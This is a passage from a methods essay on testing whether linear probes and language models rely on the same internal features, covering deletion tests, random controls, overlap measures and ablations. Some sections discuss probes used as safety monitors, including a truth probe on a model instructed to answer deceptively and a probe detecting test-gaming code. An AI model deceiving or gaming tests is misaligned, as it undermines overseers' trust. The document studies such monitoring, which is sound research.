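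The number of latents Diera and Scherp selected depends heavily on a cap they set beforehand. They considered at most 327 latents, 1% of the dictionary, and chose the smallest size on a fixed list at which the selected latents had at least 90% of the effect that all 327 had on the probe. If every latent contributed equally, this rule would require 295 latents, and they would choose 296, the next size on the list. They did choose 296 for two of their three models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. For these models, the cut-off is not evidence that the effect is concentrated in the top latents, and a higher cap could well have led to a higher cut-off. Llama 3.1 8B needed 256, which suggests some concentration.

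### Attribution and performance

Covering 90% of the attribution can take many more features than preserving 90% of the performance, which may be why Bhandari and colleagues' figure of half of all features is so much larger than the cut-offs of ten neurons or 128 latents. Suppose one feature moves a prediction by 10 and a hundred others move it by 0.1 each, half up and half down. The absolute contributions add up to 20, so covering 90% of them takes the large feature and 80 small ones. But the small features cancel out, so the large one alone gives the right prediction.

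In their other experiment, they replaced the coordinates with directions from a singular value decomposition, which orders directions by how much of the overall size of the activations lies along them. They kept the first $k$ directions and fitted a new probe for each $k$. Covering 90% of the attribution took about 270–290 of the 576 directions, but a new probe on only the first 64 kept 85% of the full probe's above-chance performance on the kind of questions it was trained on.

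The attributions also show why a single mask for all inputs may have to be large. Bhandari and colleagues listed the directions that contributed most to the probe's output for each of 200 inputs and compared the lists in pairs. When their overlap scores are converted into counts, two lists of 30 directions shared about 9, where chance would give fewer than 2. Two lists of 300 shared about 177, only slightly more than the 156 expected by chance. Different inputs therefore share a small core of important directions, but the rest vary from input to input. If a model's importance scores follow the same pattern, a mask that works for all names must keep many more features than any single name needs.

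### Why random features sometimes do well

A cut-off is hard to interpret unless we know how many randomly chosen features would perform as well. For the grammar probe, Wang, Qiu and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers, used the lasso to select between 0.01% and 0.5% of the neurons, and fitted a new probe to the selected ones. They trained it on ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, then tested it on pairs of sentences written to differ in grammaticality. They compared each selection with random sets of the same size, averaged over 30 draws. The random sets performed above chance, but the selected neurons did better, by a margin that grew as fewer neurons were kept.

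With SAE latents, by contrast, random sets had less than 10% of the effect of the top-ranked ones in Diera and Scherp's experiment. This is probably because a random set contains few active latents, whereas almost every coordinate is active and many carry a little of the information. A random control is therefore much easier to beat with latents than with coordinates, so beating it is weaker evidence for the ranking. A fairer control would draw random sets from latents that are active about as often as the top-ranked ones.

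### How the test data change the answer

The same probe can need many more features on one dataset than on another. Bhandari and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and also tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark of factual errors, and PopQA, which asks about more obscure people and things. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows how much of the full probe's margin above 0.5 remained.

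| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 128 | 90% | 98% | 77% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 32 | 82% | 86% | 26% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | Not significant |

A researcher who wants to keep 80% of the margin could stop at 32 directions after testing on TriviaQA or HaluEval, but would need 256 for PopQA. The tolerance matters just as much. Asking for 95% instead of 80% raises the cut-off on TriviaQA from 32 to 576. (Bhandari and colleagues chose the best layer again for each number of directions, so the rows do not all describe the same vector.)

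Keeping more features does not always make a probe generalise better. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". On test sentences in another language, a probe using only the latent that a language model rated most relevant scored 0.024 AUROC higher than a probe using eight latents. The additional latents included one for objects and materials in scientific experiments, which presumably matched an incidental pattern in the training sentences.

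The number of features the model itself needs also varies with the task. Takeshita and colleagues removed half of the final hidden vector of Llama 3.1 8B, just before the model uses it to choose a token. The model kept about 85% of its original score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 1% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice answer takes one token, while a math solution takes many, and one mistake can ruin the rest. A mask that preserves the model's answers about death years may still damage its answers to other questions, so researchers should check the mask on the same question that the ranking explains.

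### Setting and reporting a cut-off

Other researchers should be able to apply the same definition to the same scores and get the same cut-off. Let $S(k)$ be the probe's score with the top $k$ features, $S_{\text{full}}$ its score with all of them, and $S_0$ the score for guessing. Choose a tolerance $\tau$, such as 0.95. The cut-off is the smallest tested $k$ for which

$$S(k') \ge S_0 + \tau\,(S_{\text{full}} - S_0)$$

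at $k' = k$ and at every larger size tested.

Subtracting $S_0$ prevents a probe from getting credit for guessing. This changes nothing for $R^2$, where $S_0$ is 0, but it can matter a lot for other scores. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 85% of its score but only about 77% of its margin above guessing. In Takeshita and colleagues' results on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B appeared to keep 96.5% of its score with half of its final vector. But it scored exactly 50.07 whichever half they removed, and so did Qwen 2.5 7B. About half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, so a model that never gives an answer would score about 50. With half of the vector removed, both models had probably lost most of the ability that the test is meant to measure.

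The condition on larger sizes guards against lucky results. Suppose a researcher tests five sizes that are all slightly too small, and noise gives each an independent 20% chance of passing. There is a 67% chance that at least one passes, in which case a rule that accepts any passing size would give a cut-off that is too low.

The researcher should fix $\tau$ and the list of sizes before seeing the results, choose $k$ on validation data, and use the test set only to measure the score at the chosen size. Diera and Scherp describe their selection inconsistently, saying in one place that they used held-out validation data and in another that they used the training data. Wang and colleagues appear to have read their cut-offs from the test curves.

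Because any tolerance is partly arbitrary, the whole curve is more useful than the cut-off. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted this approach for a related problem, comparing methods that find the parts of a language model responsible for a task. They measure faithfulness (the share of behaviour preserved) at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model. Then they summarise the curve $f(k)$ with two areas:

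$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the fraction kept. A method scores better on the first area when it finds parts that support the behaviour. The second area measures how far the selection departs from the full model in either direction, so a selection that outperforms the model also scores worse. To use these areas for a probe, a researcher can replace $f(k)$ with the share of the probe's score that remains.

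In deletion tests, both areas depend mostly on sizes at which almost any selection would do well. This is because $k$ runs along a linear scale, where sizes between 50% and 100% take up half the width and sizes below 10% take up only a tenth. Plotting $k$ on a logarithmic scale gives more room to the small sizes, where the grammar experiment found the clearest difference between selected and random neurons.

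Each point on the curve also needs repeated runs. The researcher should split the names into training and test sets several times, recompute the feature ranking from each training set, and draw new random feature sets at every size. The number of draws needed depends on how much the scores vary between random sets. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, their average has a standard error of 0.022 with five draws and 0.009 with thirty, so five draws would be too few to detect a difference of 0.02.

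Finally, the researcher should calculate how many randomly chosen coordinates a refitted probe needs to meet the same tolerance. Suppose a refitted death-year probe needs the top 820 coordinates. If it needs 900 random ones, the ranking is barely better than random selection, and the 20% figure mainly reflects how widely death-year information is spread across the vector. If it needs 3,300, the top-ranked coordinates are unusually informative about death years.

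## Whether a surviving probe shows shared reliance

A probe that passes a feature-removal test is evidence of shared reliance only to the extent that it would probably have failed if it and the model relied on different features. This applies even to a carefully run test. Suppose a death-year probe works on the model's top 820 coordinates, and matching its score takes 3,300 random ones. That result alone doesn't establish that the probe and the model rely on the same features. Wang and colleagues drew that conclusion from a test with fewer controls. They reasoned that if the two rely on the same features, the probe should make similar predictions from the features that matter most to the model's answer, and they found that it did.

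How strongly survival supports shared reliance depends on how often a probe that shares none of the model's features would also survive. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of shared reliance starts at 50% and that a probe which shares the model's features would survive the test 95% of the time. If a probe that shares none of them would survive 80% of the time, as it might when every coordinate carries some of the information, survival raises the probability of shared reliance to only 54%. If such a probe would survive 10% of the time, the probability rises to 90%.

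### The argument in full

Write $K$ for the set of features that the mask keeps. The inference needs four premises:

1. The importance scores identify features that the model uses, so its answer depends on $K$.
2. The probe still works when it has only $K$.
3. The probe would not work as well on an equal number of other features.
4. What the probe reads in $K$ is what the model uses in $K$.

Therefore, the probe and the model rely on the same features.

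This argument is strongest when the probe is unchanged and $K$ is small. The ranking comes from $\psi$ and the probe's weights come from the true death years, so neither is derived from the other. For the names with the most consistent answers, the original probe kept its rank correlation using only about 205 of the 4,096 coordinates. If the probe depended on 205 coordinates unrelated to the model's top 205, the two sets would share only about 10 ($205^2/4{,}096$), and the probe would probably fail. The simplest explanation for its success is that the vector stores the death year in one set of coordinates that both the model and the probe use.

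If deleting everything outside $K$ barely changes a linear probe's predictions, then the terms inside $K$ produce those predictions, unless the deleted terms cancel out. Survival is therefore close to proof that the original probe relies on $K$. If the model also relies on $K$, the two share reliance on $K$ as a set. This is a substantial result if $K$ contains ten features, but much less so if it contains 1,230.

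### Do the scores find what the model uses?

Tiwari and colleagues ranked SAE latents by how sensitive Gemma-2-9B's preference for "True" over "False" was to each one. Deleting the top 16 flipped the model's answer on 5.4% of statements, compared with 0.8% for 16 random latents. But deleting another 16, chosen for their contribution to a truth probe's output, flipped 17.6%, so the ranking had missed latents with a larger effect. The ranking used the gradient without the activation, which meant a latent could score highly while being almost inactive. AttnLRP avoids this fault by taking activations into account, but a reasonable-looking ranking can still be a poor guide to what the model uses.

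Deleting features while the model runs can miss features that matter. Antverg and Belinkov set neurons to zero in multilingual BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer. In most of their settings, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2 without making the model's word predictions any worse. When they zeroed 50 neurons that ranked highly for Spanish grammatical gender, the error rate was 1%. When they instead shifted those 50 neurons towards the values typical of the other gender, the error rate was 49%, and in 37% of cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. The neurons therefore influenced the output, even though zeroing them had almost no effect. A ranking may still be right if deleting its top features leaves the model's answer unchanged.

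A defender of the argument can reply that the ranking doesn't have to be very accurate. Random errors replace useful features with useless ones, which makes low-first deletion harder for a probe to survive. Survival with a noisy ranking is therefore better evidence than survival with a perfect one.

This reply works only if the ranking's errors are unrelated to what the probe reads, and there is a reason to doubt that. An AttnLRP score is a modified gradient times the activation $h_i$, and a coordinate's contribution to the probe is $w_i h_i$. Both contain $h_i$, so coordinates that vary a lot can rank highly for both readers even if the gradients and the weights have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that a tenth of the coordinates vary ten times as much as the others, that the coordinates are uncorrelated, and that the probe's weights are all about the same size. The highly variable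 tenth then accounts for

$$\frac{0.1 \times 10^2}{0.1 \times 10^2 + 0.9 \times 1^2} = 92\%$$

of the variance in the probe's predictions. A ranking that only measured variability would let the probe survive on 10% of the coordinates.

### What it means for "the probe" to "still work"

A probe that still scores well after deletion may capture only part of the information the model needs. Barenholtz found that a death-year probe on Llama-2-7B could barely order deaths within a century. If the probe on Llama 3.1 8B is similar, a high $R^2$ after deletion mostly means that information about the century remains. To answer "1799", the model also needs finer information, which it may take from features the probe doesn't use.

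A bigger problem is that remove-and-retrain tests a new probe. If the new probe succeeds, information about death years is available in $K$, but the original probe may not have relied on $K$.

Comparing the two probes' predictions doesn't answer it. With plenty of training data and a negligible ridge penalty, the refitted probe's prediction is the best linear approximation to the full probe's prediction that $K$ allows. The correlation between the two sets of predictions is then

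$$\sqrt{\frac{R^2_K}{R^2_{\text{full}}}}$$

where $R^2_K$ is the refitted probe's score. Scores of 0.95 and 0.99 imply a correlation of 0.98, whichever features the original probe used. The two probes could agree about nearly every name and have no features in common.

Refitting can change which features a probe uses even if the researcher deletes nothing. Tiwari and colleagues fitted logistic probes to predict the model's instructed answer, varying only the strength of the penalty on large weights. Every version was at least 98% accurate on its training data. But of the top 30 features in the probe with no penalty, only about 23 were also in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest. (These counts are converted from the overlap scores they report.) Remove and retrain normally involves choosing a new penalty at every retained fraction, so some of the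 change in a probe's features may come from the penalty rather than the deletion.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* contains a partial remedy. If the original model explicitly selects features, as the lasso does, researchers should mask the inputs it ignores before retraining, so that the new model cannot start using them. For a probe, this means refitting on only the features in $K$ that the original probe used. Ridge regression rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so a ridge probe needs a threshold for what counts as "used".

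The unchanged probe is a better test of reliance, but it has to work on vectors unlike those it was trained on. Shifts and shrinkage are easy to correct with a new slope and constant. Broken cancellation is harder. Suppose

$$h_1 = z + \eta, \qquad h_2 = \eta$$

where $z$ is the standardised death year, with a variance of 1, and $\eta$ is unrelated noise with a variance of 4. The full probe computes $h_1 - h_2 = z$ and is always right. Now suppose that the model also takes $z$ from $h_1$ but removes the noise with the help of other tokens' vectors, which the probe doesn't have. The mask keeps $h_1$ and deletes $h_2$. The original probe then predicts $z + \eta$, and its $R^2$ is $1 - 4 = -3$. It has failed completely, even though it and the model both read the death year from $h_1$. Refitting raises the score only to 0.2.

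The unchanged probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence against shared reliance than its success would be for it. A nonlinear probe's failures are even harder to interpret, because masked vectors can push its internal units into ranges they never reached in training.

### Would other features do as well?

Researchers need a random control because a random set of features is often enough for a probe to predict well. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a medical question incorrectly. The probes used neuron activations from one MLP block at the last token of the prompt. The researchers ranked neurons by how well each one separated correct from incorrect answers, then used AUROC to compare the selected neurons with random ones.

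| Model | Whole layer | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.769 | 0.808 | 0.807 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.782 | 0.796 | 0.789 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.739 | 0.767 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.815 | 0.863 | 0.859 |

The selected neurons had a clear advantage only in sets smaller than about 50, and the advantage had disappeared by about 300 neurons. Random sets of 500 also beat the whole layer in all four models, probably because a probe with fewer inputs overfits less. So a refitted probe can match the full vector's score without keeping everything the full probe used.

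A finding by Nanda and colleagues helps explain why random sets do so well. In image networks, they found that a large enough set of $k$ random neurons was about as useful to a probe as the first $k$ principal components, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most. A random set of that size therefore captures most of the variation that any $k$ dimensions could. The number of neurons a probe needs still depends on the task. With one network, they could discard 90% of the neurons and keep at least 90% of the full accuracy on CIFAR-10, but on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower they could discard only 20%. Each property therefore needs its own random control, even in the same layer.

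The random sets should also resemble the selected set in properties unrelated to the ranking. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which describes a detector of factual errors, compared each set of selected neurons with 250 random sets with the same number of neurons from each layer, so the selected neurons couldn't score higher just by coming from a better layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons outperformed the random average for every model and set size. Outside TriviaQA, their advantage lasted only up to 64 neurons for a Mistral model and, by a slight margin, up to 128 for a Llama model. In a single-layer test, the equivalent is to match the variances of the coordinates.

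The second control keeps only the least important features, in the same number as $K$. At 20%, it keeps the bottom 20% of the vector, whereas high-first deletion removes the top 20% and keeps the remaining 80%.

Neither control is enough on its own. Suppose two coordinates hold exact copies of the death year, one at the top of the model's ranking and one at the bottom. A probe refitted on the top 20% of coordinates scores 1. A random 20% includes at least one copy only 36% of the time ($1 - 0.8^2$), so probes refitted on random sets average 0.36, and the top set looks unusually informative. But a probe refitted on the bottom 20% also scores 1, which reveals the second copy.

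Suppose a quarter of the coordinates never vary and the rest all carry the same faint signal, as in the earlier spread-out example. If the ranking puts the constant coordinates last, a refitted probe scores 0.96 on the top 20% and 0 on the bottom 20%. A random 20% scores 0.95, so the large gap between top and bottom shows little more than that the ranking separates the constant coordinates from the rest.

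For a refitted probe, the results suggest the following:

| Most important | Random | Least important | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | The information is concentrated in the model's top features. |
| High | High | High | The information is spread across the vector, and the ranking makes little difference. |
| High | High | Low | The information is widespread, but the lowest-ranked features hold little of it. |
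| High | Low | High | There are separate concentrated copies, at least one of them among the lowest-ranked features. |
| Low | Low or high | High | The information that the probe can read lies mostly outside the model's top features. |

For the original probe, the same patterns describe where its own reliance is concentrated, subject to the problems of shifting, shrinkage and cancellation.

All the sets being compared need the same type of probe. Antverg and Belinkov tested two types on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. Both types usually did better on top-ranked neurons than on random ones, and better on random ones than on bottom-ranked ones. But in some settings, a probe that modelled each neuron with a bell curve did better on its bottom-ranked neurons than a linear probe did on its top-ranked ones, partly by memorising words.

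### Do the probe and the model read the same thing?

Even if the first three premises are true, the probe and the model may use different parts of $K$. *Refit the Probe* gives an example in which the vector holds two copies of the same quantity, $h = (y, y)$. If the model uses the first copy and the probe uses the second, they always get the same value of $y$ but have no features in common.

An accurate ranking ranks the first copy highest. If the mask keeps only that copy, the original probe fails, as it should. A refitted probe uses the first copy instead and scores perfectly, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of shared reliance.

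The original probe gives the right result only if the mask separates the copies. In a test that keeps 30% of the coordinates, a copy that the model does not use for its answer has a 30% chance of being in $K$ if its importance score is pure noise. The chance is higher if $\psi$ uses that copy for something else. If that copy is in $K$, the original probe survives by reading it, even though the model takes its answer from the other copy.

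Ridge regression gives identical copies equal weights, but it favors the larger copy when they differ in scale. If $h = (y, cy)$, the weights are in the ratio $1 : c$, so the copies' contributions to the prediction are in the ratio $1 : c^2$. When the second copy is three times as large as the first, it supplies 90% of the prediction, whichever copy the model uses.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, gave an earlier version of the example and looked for this kind of redundancy in BERT. They estimated how much information the layer-4 vectors carry about a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. The first half of the vector had 2.2 nats (a unit of information), the second half 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the total would be about 4.8, so most of it must be in both. (The method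 estimates lower bounds, so these figures are approximate.)

Their remedy was the dropout probe, which loses a different random set of inputs at each training step and so learns to use every copy. When they used these probes to edit BERT's vectors, they found signs that some fine-tuned versions used syntax where earlier methods had found none. This suggests that ordinary probes had been reading copies that the model didn't use. A dropout probe is less suitable for the question here because it reads every copy. It is likely to survive on any copy the model uses, and it can't show which copy an existing safety monitor reads.

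A mismatch is also possible without any redundancy. Suppose two coordinates each carry two properties:

$$h_1 = u + v, \qquad h_2 = u - v$$

Let $v$ be the death year and $u$ be how familiar the name is. The model uses $h_1 + h_2 = 2u$ to determine whether it gives a year or writes "I don't know". It gets the digits of the year from other coordinates, in a form that no linear probe can read. The probe computes $(h_1 - h_2)/2 = v$.

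Both coordinates rank highly for the model because the answer "1799" depends on the model giving a year at all. With or without refitting, the probe works perfectly if the mask keeps both coordinates and fails if it deletes them. Random sets that miss either coordinate do worse. Every deletion test therefore points to shared reliance, which is correct if features are coordinates. But the probe and the model use different information. The model reads the direction $(1, 1)$ and the probe reads $(1, -1)$, which is at right angles to it, so they rely on different features if features are directions. Adding a small amount to $h_1$ and subtracting it from $h_2$ would reveal this difference by changing the probe's estimate but not the model's answer. Deletion can't reveal it because it removes both properties at once.

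The best way to address this objection is to make $K$ smaller. The probe and the model can each use 600 features from a set of 1,230 without sharing any, but a set of ten leaves much less room for this. A smaller $K$ helps address the possibility that they use separate copies of the same information, but not the possibility that a single feature carries two properties.

There is also evidence that such mismatches occur in practice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced the features that feed a probe and those that feed the model's output in Llama-3.2-1B. Deleting features found only in the probe's circuit changed the probe's score appreciably for three of four concepts, but did not flip any of the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues note that in base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, a probe can fit well while the model gives disorganised answers that often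 do not address the question. In those cases, the information is in the vector, but the model does not turn it into a correct answer.

### Deleting the model's most important features

High-first deletion seems to avoid some of these problems because it tests whether the probe needs the model's features, rather than whether those features are sufficient for it. But there is still more than one possible explanation whether or not the probe's performance drops.

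If the original probe's score drops, the probe may have relied on the deleted features for information about death years. It may also have used them only to cancel noise, or the replacement values may have shifted its predictions. Deleting random sets of features with similar variances shows how much of the drop any deletion of that size would cause. If the score doesn't drop, the probe may not use the deleted features, or their contributions may have cancelled out. The probe may also draw on so many features that losing a fifth of the vector hardly matters, or the ranking may have missed the features that the model uses.

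If a refitted probe's score doesn't drop, the remaining features hold enough information to replace what the researcher deleted. The original probe could still have relied entirely on the deleted features. In the two-copy example, if the original probe and the model both read only the first copy, a probe refitted after that copy is deleted will use the second and score just as well, even though the original probe and the model relied on exactly the same features.

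The most informative result of refitting is a large drop in the probe's score. With enough data, the refitted probe is close to the best linear probe the remaining features allow. If the original probe scored 0.90 on the full vector and the refitted probe scores 0.30, no linear probe could score 0.90 without the deleted features. The original probe must therefore have relied on at least some of them, even though the researcher never ran it on masked vectors. If deleting the same features also changes the model's answer, the probe and the model both rely on that set.

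The probe and the model may rely on different members of the set, or read different properties from the same members. The bound also fails if there is too little training data to find a good replacement probe. Removing redundant vectors rarely causes such a drop, so not finding one is weak evidence against shared reliance.

### What each result supports

In the table, a probe "survives" low-first deletion only if it clearly beats both random features and the least important features. A "drop" in high-first deletion is one clearly larger than random deletion causes. The table applies when the researcher used one mask for all names and checked the ranking on the model itself.

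| Test | Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-first, original probe | Survives | The probe's predictions come mostly from features that matter to the model. | Whether the two use the same members of that set, and the same information in them |
| Low-first, original probe | Fails | The probe also needs features that matter less to the model. | Whether those features carry the property or only cancel noise, and whether the mask shifted or shrank the predictions |
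| Low-first, refitted probe | Survives | The model's top features hold unusually accessible information about the property. | What the original probe relied on, and whether the model uses that information |
| Low-first, refitted probe | Fails | A linear probe cannot get enough information from the model's top features alone. | Whether the model uses them nonlinearly, and whether the original probe used them in combination with others |
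| High-first, original probe | Drops | The probe's predictions depend on the model's top features. | Whether it reads the property there, cancels noise or suffers from a shift |
| High-first, original probe | No drop | The probe can work without the model's top features. | Whether deleted contributions cancelled out, and whether the probe's reliance is too widely spread to show |
| High-first, refitted probe | Drops | Any accurate linear probe, including the original, needs some of the model's top features. | Whether the probe and the model need the same members, and for the same information |
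| High-first, refitted probe | No drop | The remaining features hold enough information for a linear probe. | Whether the original probe relied on the deleted features anyway |

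## Comparing the probe's features with the model's by ablation

The deletion tests rank features only by their importance to the model's answer, and they measure the effect of deletion only on the probe. A more direct design ranks the features twice, once by importance to the model's answer and once by importance to the probe's prediction. The researcher compares the two rankings, then removes features while the language model runs (ablation) and records the effect on both the answer and the prediction. This can reveal features that only the model or only the probe relies on, even when a low-first mask would have kept them all.

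### Two rankings, three sets

For the death-year probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the design would work like this:

1. Rank the 4,096 coordinates by the average size of their importance scores for the year the model gives. Wang and colleagues stopped at a ranking of this kind.
2. Rank them again by the average size of $w_i(h_i - \mu_i)$, their contribution to the probe's estimate.
3. Take the top $K$ coordinates from each list and sort them into three sets: shared (on both lists), probe-only and model-only.
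4. Trim the sets to the same size, and draw several random sets of that size from the other coordinates.
5. Replace one set at a time with its average values while the model answers. Record how much the probe's estimate and the model's answer change.

If both rankings are right, the results should look like this:

| Set removed | Probe's estimate | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Changes | Changes |
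| Probe-only | Changes | Stays the same |
| Model-only | Stays the same | Changes |
| Random | Stays the same | Stays the same |

When the probe is linear and reads the same layer that the researcher edits, the middle column can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and only the last column requires an experiment. For example, if removing the probe-only set changes the model's answer, the model's ranking left out features that affect that answer.

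Even a perfect match with the table doesn't show how much the probe and the model rely on the same features. A probe could get 10% of its output from shared features and 90% from probe-only ones and still produce this pattern. The researcher should also report how much of the probe's output each set of features accounts for.

### Measuring overlap

Let $A$ be the probe's top $K$ features and $B$ the model's. Two common measures are

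$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{K}, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Percentage overlap and the Jaccard index give different numbers for the same lists. Two lists of 100 features that share 50 have an overlap of 50% but a Jaccard index of 33%, because together they contain 150 different features. When the lists differ in length, researchers sometimes report recall instead, the share of the model's list that also appears on the probe's.

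Two random lists of $K$ features out of $d$ share $K^2/d$ on average. For the top 820 of 4,096 coordinates, that is 164, so an overlap of 20% is what chance alone would produce. For the top 16 of 16,384 SAE latents, the expected overlap is 0.016, so even one shared latent is notable. A hypergeometric test gives the probability that two random lists would share at least as many features as the real ones.

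If both rankings multiply by activation, inactive latents score zero and can't reach the top of either list, so $d$ should be the number of active latents rather than the size of the dictionary. With 100 active latents, two random lists of 16 would share 2.6 on average.

Counting shared features also ignores how much each one matters. Suppose the probe and the model each get 91% of their output from the same feature and 1% from each of nine others, with none of those nine in common. Their top-10 overlap is only 10%, although both rely mostly on the same feature.

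Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found a similar problem when they compared circuits, the subsets of a model's parts that are enough to perform a task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit for completing "Tirana, the capital of" and the circuit for completing "diamonds, and other" had a Jaccard index of 0.58. When the model ran on the "diamonds" circuit alone, its faithfulness on the capitals task was 0.61, but when it ran on the capitals circuit alone, its faithfulness on the "diamonds" task was only 0.2. A single overlap figure cannot predict both results. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but Hanna and colleagues point out that overlap predicts faithfulness well when it is almost zero or almost complete, so a researcher has to run the ablation for cases in between.

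### A truth probe in Gemma

Tiwari and colleagues applied most of this design to a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively, gave it factual statements about topics such as cities and inventors, and had it reply "True" or "False". The probe is a direction $w$ at layer 20, and the features are SAE latents with directions $d_i$ and activations $f_i$. The two scores for latent $i$ are

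$$\text{probe: } |w \cdot d_i|, \qquad \text{model: } \operatorname{average}\left|\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|$$

where $m$ is the model's raw score for "True" minus its raw score for "False", and the average runs over the statements. A latent enters the hidden vector as $f_i d_i$, so the gradient in the model's score equals $g \cdot d_i$, where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ with respect to the whole vector. Both scores therefore measure how well a latent's direction lines up with another vector, $w$ for the probe and $g$ for the model. Neither takes into account how active the latent is.

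| Length of each list | Latents in common | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 0.02 |
| 50 | 7 | 14% | 0.15 |
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 0.61 |
| 200 | 22 | 11% | 2.44 |

Two random lists of 16 latents would share two or more only about once in 9,400 tries, so the overlap is real. But almost 90% of each list is unshared, and the rank correlation between the two scores was only 0.10.

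Removing 16 shared latents flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only latents flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents and fell to 10% with 126. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the drop to low-ranked latents that push the answer the other way.

An ablation can also change an answer by damaging the model, so they checked coherence, the share of replies that were still "True" or "False". It stayed at 100%, but this test is easy to pass, since a model that answered "False" to everything would also score 100%. The size of the edit doesn't explain the difference, because the shared latents made up only 5.7% of the length of the hidden vector, compared with 13.9% for the 16 latents best aligned with the probe.

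Of the model's 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues treat this consistency in direction as a sign that the latents control the answer. But much of it arises because the model had answered "True" 710 times and "False" only 90 times before the ablation. The ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the ablation did not make the model more honest.

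The order of the three sets was the same in repeat experiments on five samples of the data. It also stayed the same when the latents were ranked on half of the statements and tested on the other half, but the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared latents against 8.5% for probe-only ones. The effect varied with the topic and wording of the statements. In a balanced sample, removing shared latents flipped 24% of answers to affirmative statements about Spanish translations, but none to affirmative statements about which class an animal belongs to. On negated versions of these statements, it flipped 13% and 14%, respectively.

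The probe's own response complicates the interpretation. The table compares sets of 16 latents, averaged over five samples:

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the probe's output | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradient for the model | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

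Removing the shared latents affects the model but barely changes the probe's output, so they are weak evidence that the two rely on the same features. The latents in the top row are better evidence because removing them has the largest effect on both. Tiwari and colleagues chose these latents using only the probe, by finding a small set whose activations and alignment together reproduce its output. Only 3 of the 16 are among the latents best aligned with $w$. The low overlap between the two rankings may therefore reflect the use of alignment to measure probe reliance more than the probe itself.

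Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, about the same as the top row. (Removing one direction need not erase the property. *Refit the Probe* describes a case in which it changed the model's behaviour and left the property decodable.)

These results come from one model, one layer, one dictionary and one task. The method also requires a dictionary that contains the features the probe uses, and a given dictionary may not. Tiwari and colleagues tried the same method on a probe in Qwen3-8B that detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's output. Removing the top latents flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed vectors, but almost none on the real ones. A researcher who tested only the reconstructed vectors would have concluded that the probe depended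 on those latents.

### Tracing a probe's score and the next token

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* compares the probe and the model at an earlier stage of the computation. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a network that replaces a model's MLP blocks and expresses their outputs as sums of sparse features. A feature from one layer can also contribute to the outputs of later layers. With the transcoder, one can pick a number the model computes and trace which earlier features raised or lowered it.

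For each prompt, the researchers traced a linear probe's score and the model's raw score for the next token. They removed the features found only in the probe's circuit, those found only in the token's circuit, and those found in both. Most of these features come before the probe, so the change in the probe's score is an experimental result rather than just arithmetic.

The table below gives the results for Gemma-2-2B, with 50 prompts per concept. Each cell gives the change in the probe's score, then the share of prompts on which the model's top next token changed.

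| Concept | Original score | Probe-only removed | Model-only removed | Shared removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2, 0% | −0.7, 100% | −66.0, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4, 0% | +0.4, 100% | −27.7, 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1, 0% | +0.5, 92% | +10.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0, 25% | 0.0, 100% | −38.9, 67% |

(The reasoning probe had a negative score on these prompts, so a positive change means a weaker signal.)

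Toxicity and sentiment match the expected pattern almost exactly. Removing probe-only features sharply lowers the probe's score without changing any output tokens, while removing model-only features changes output tokens without sharply lowering the probe's score.

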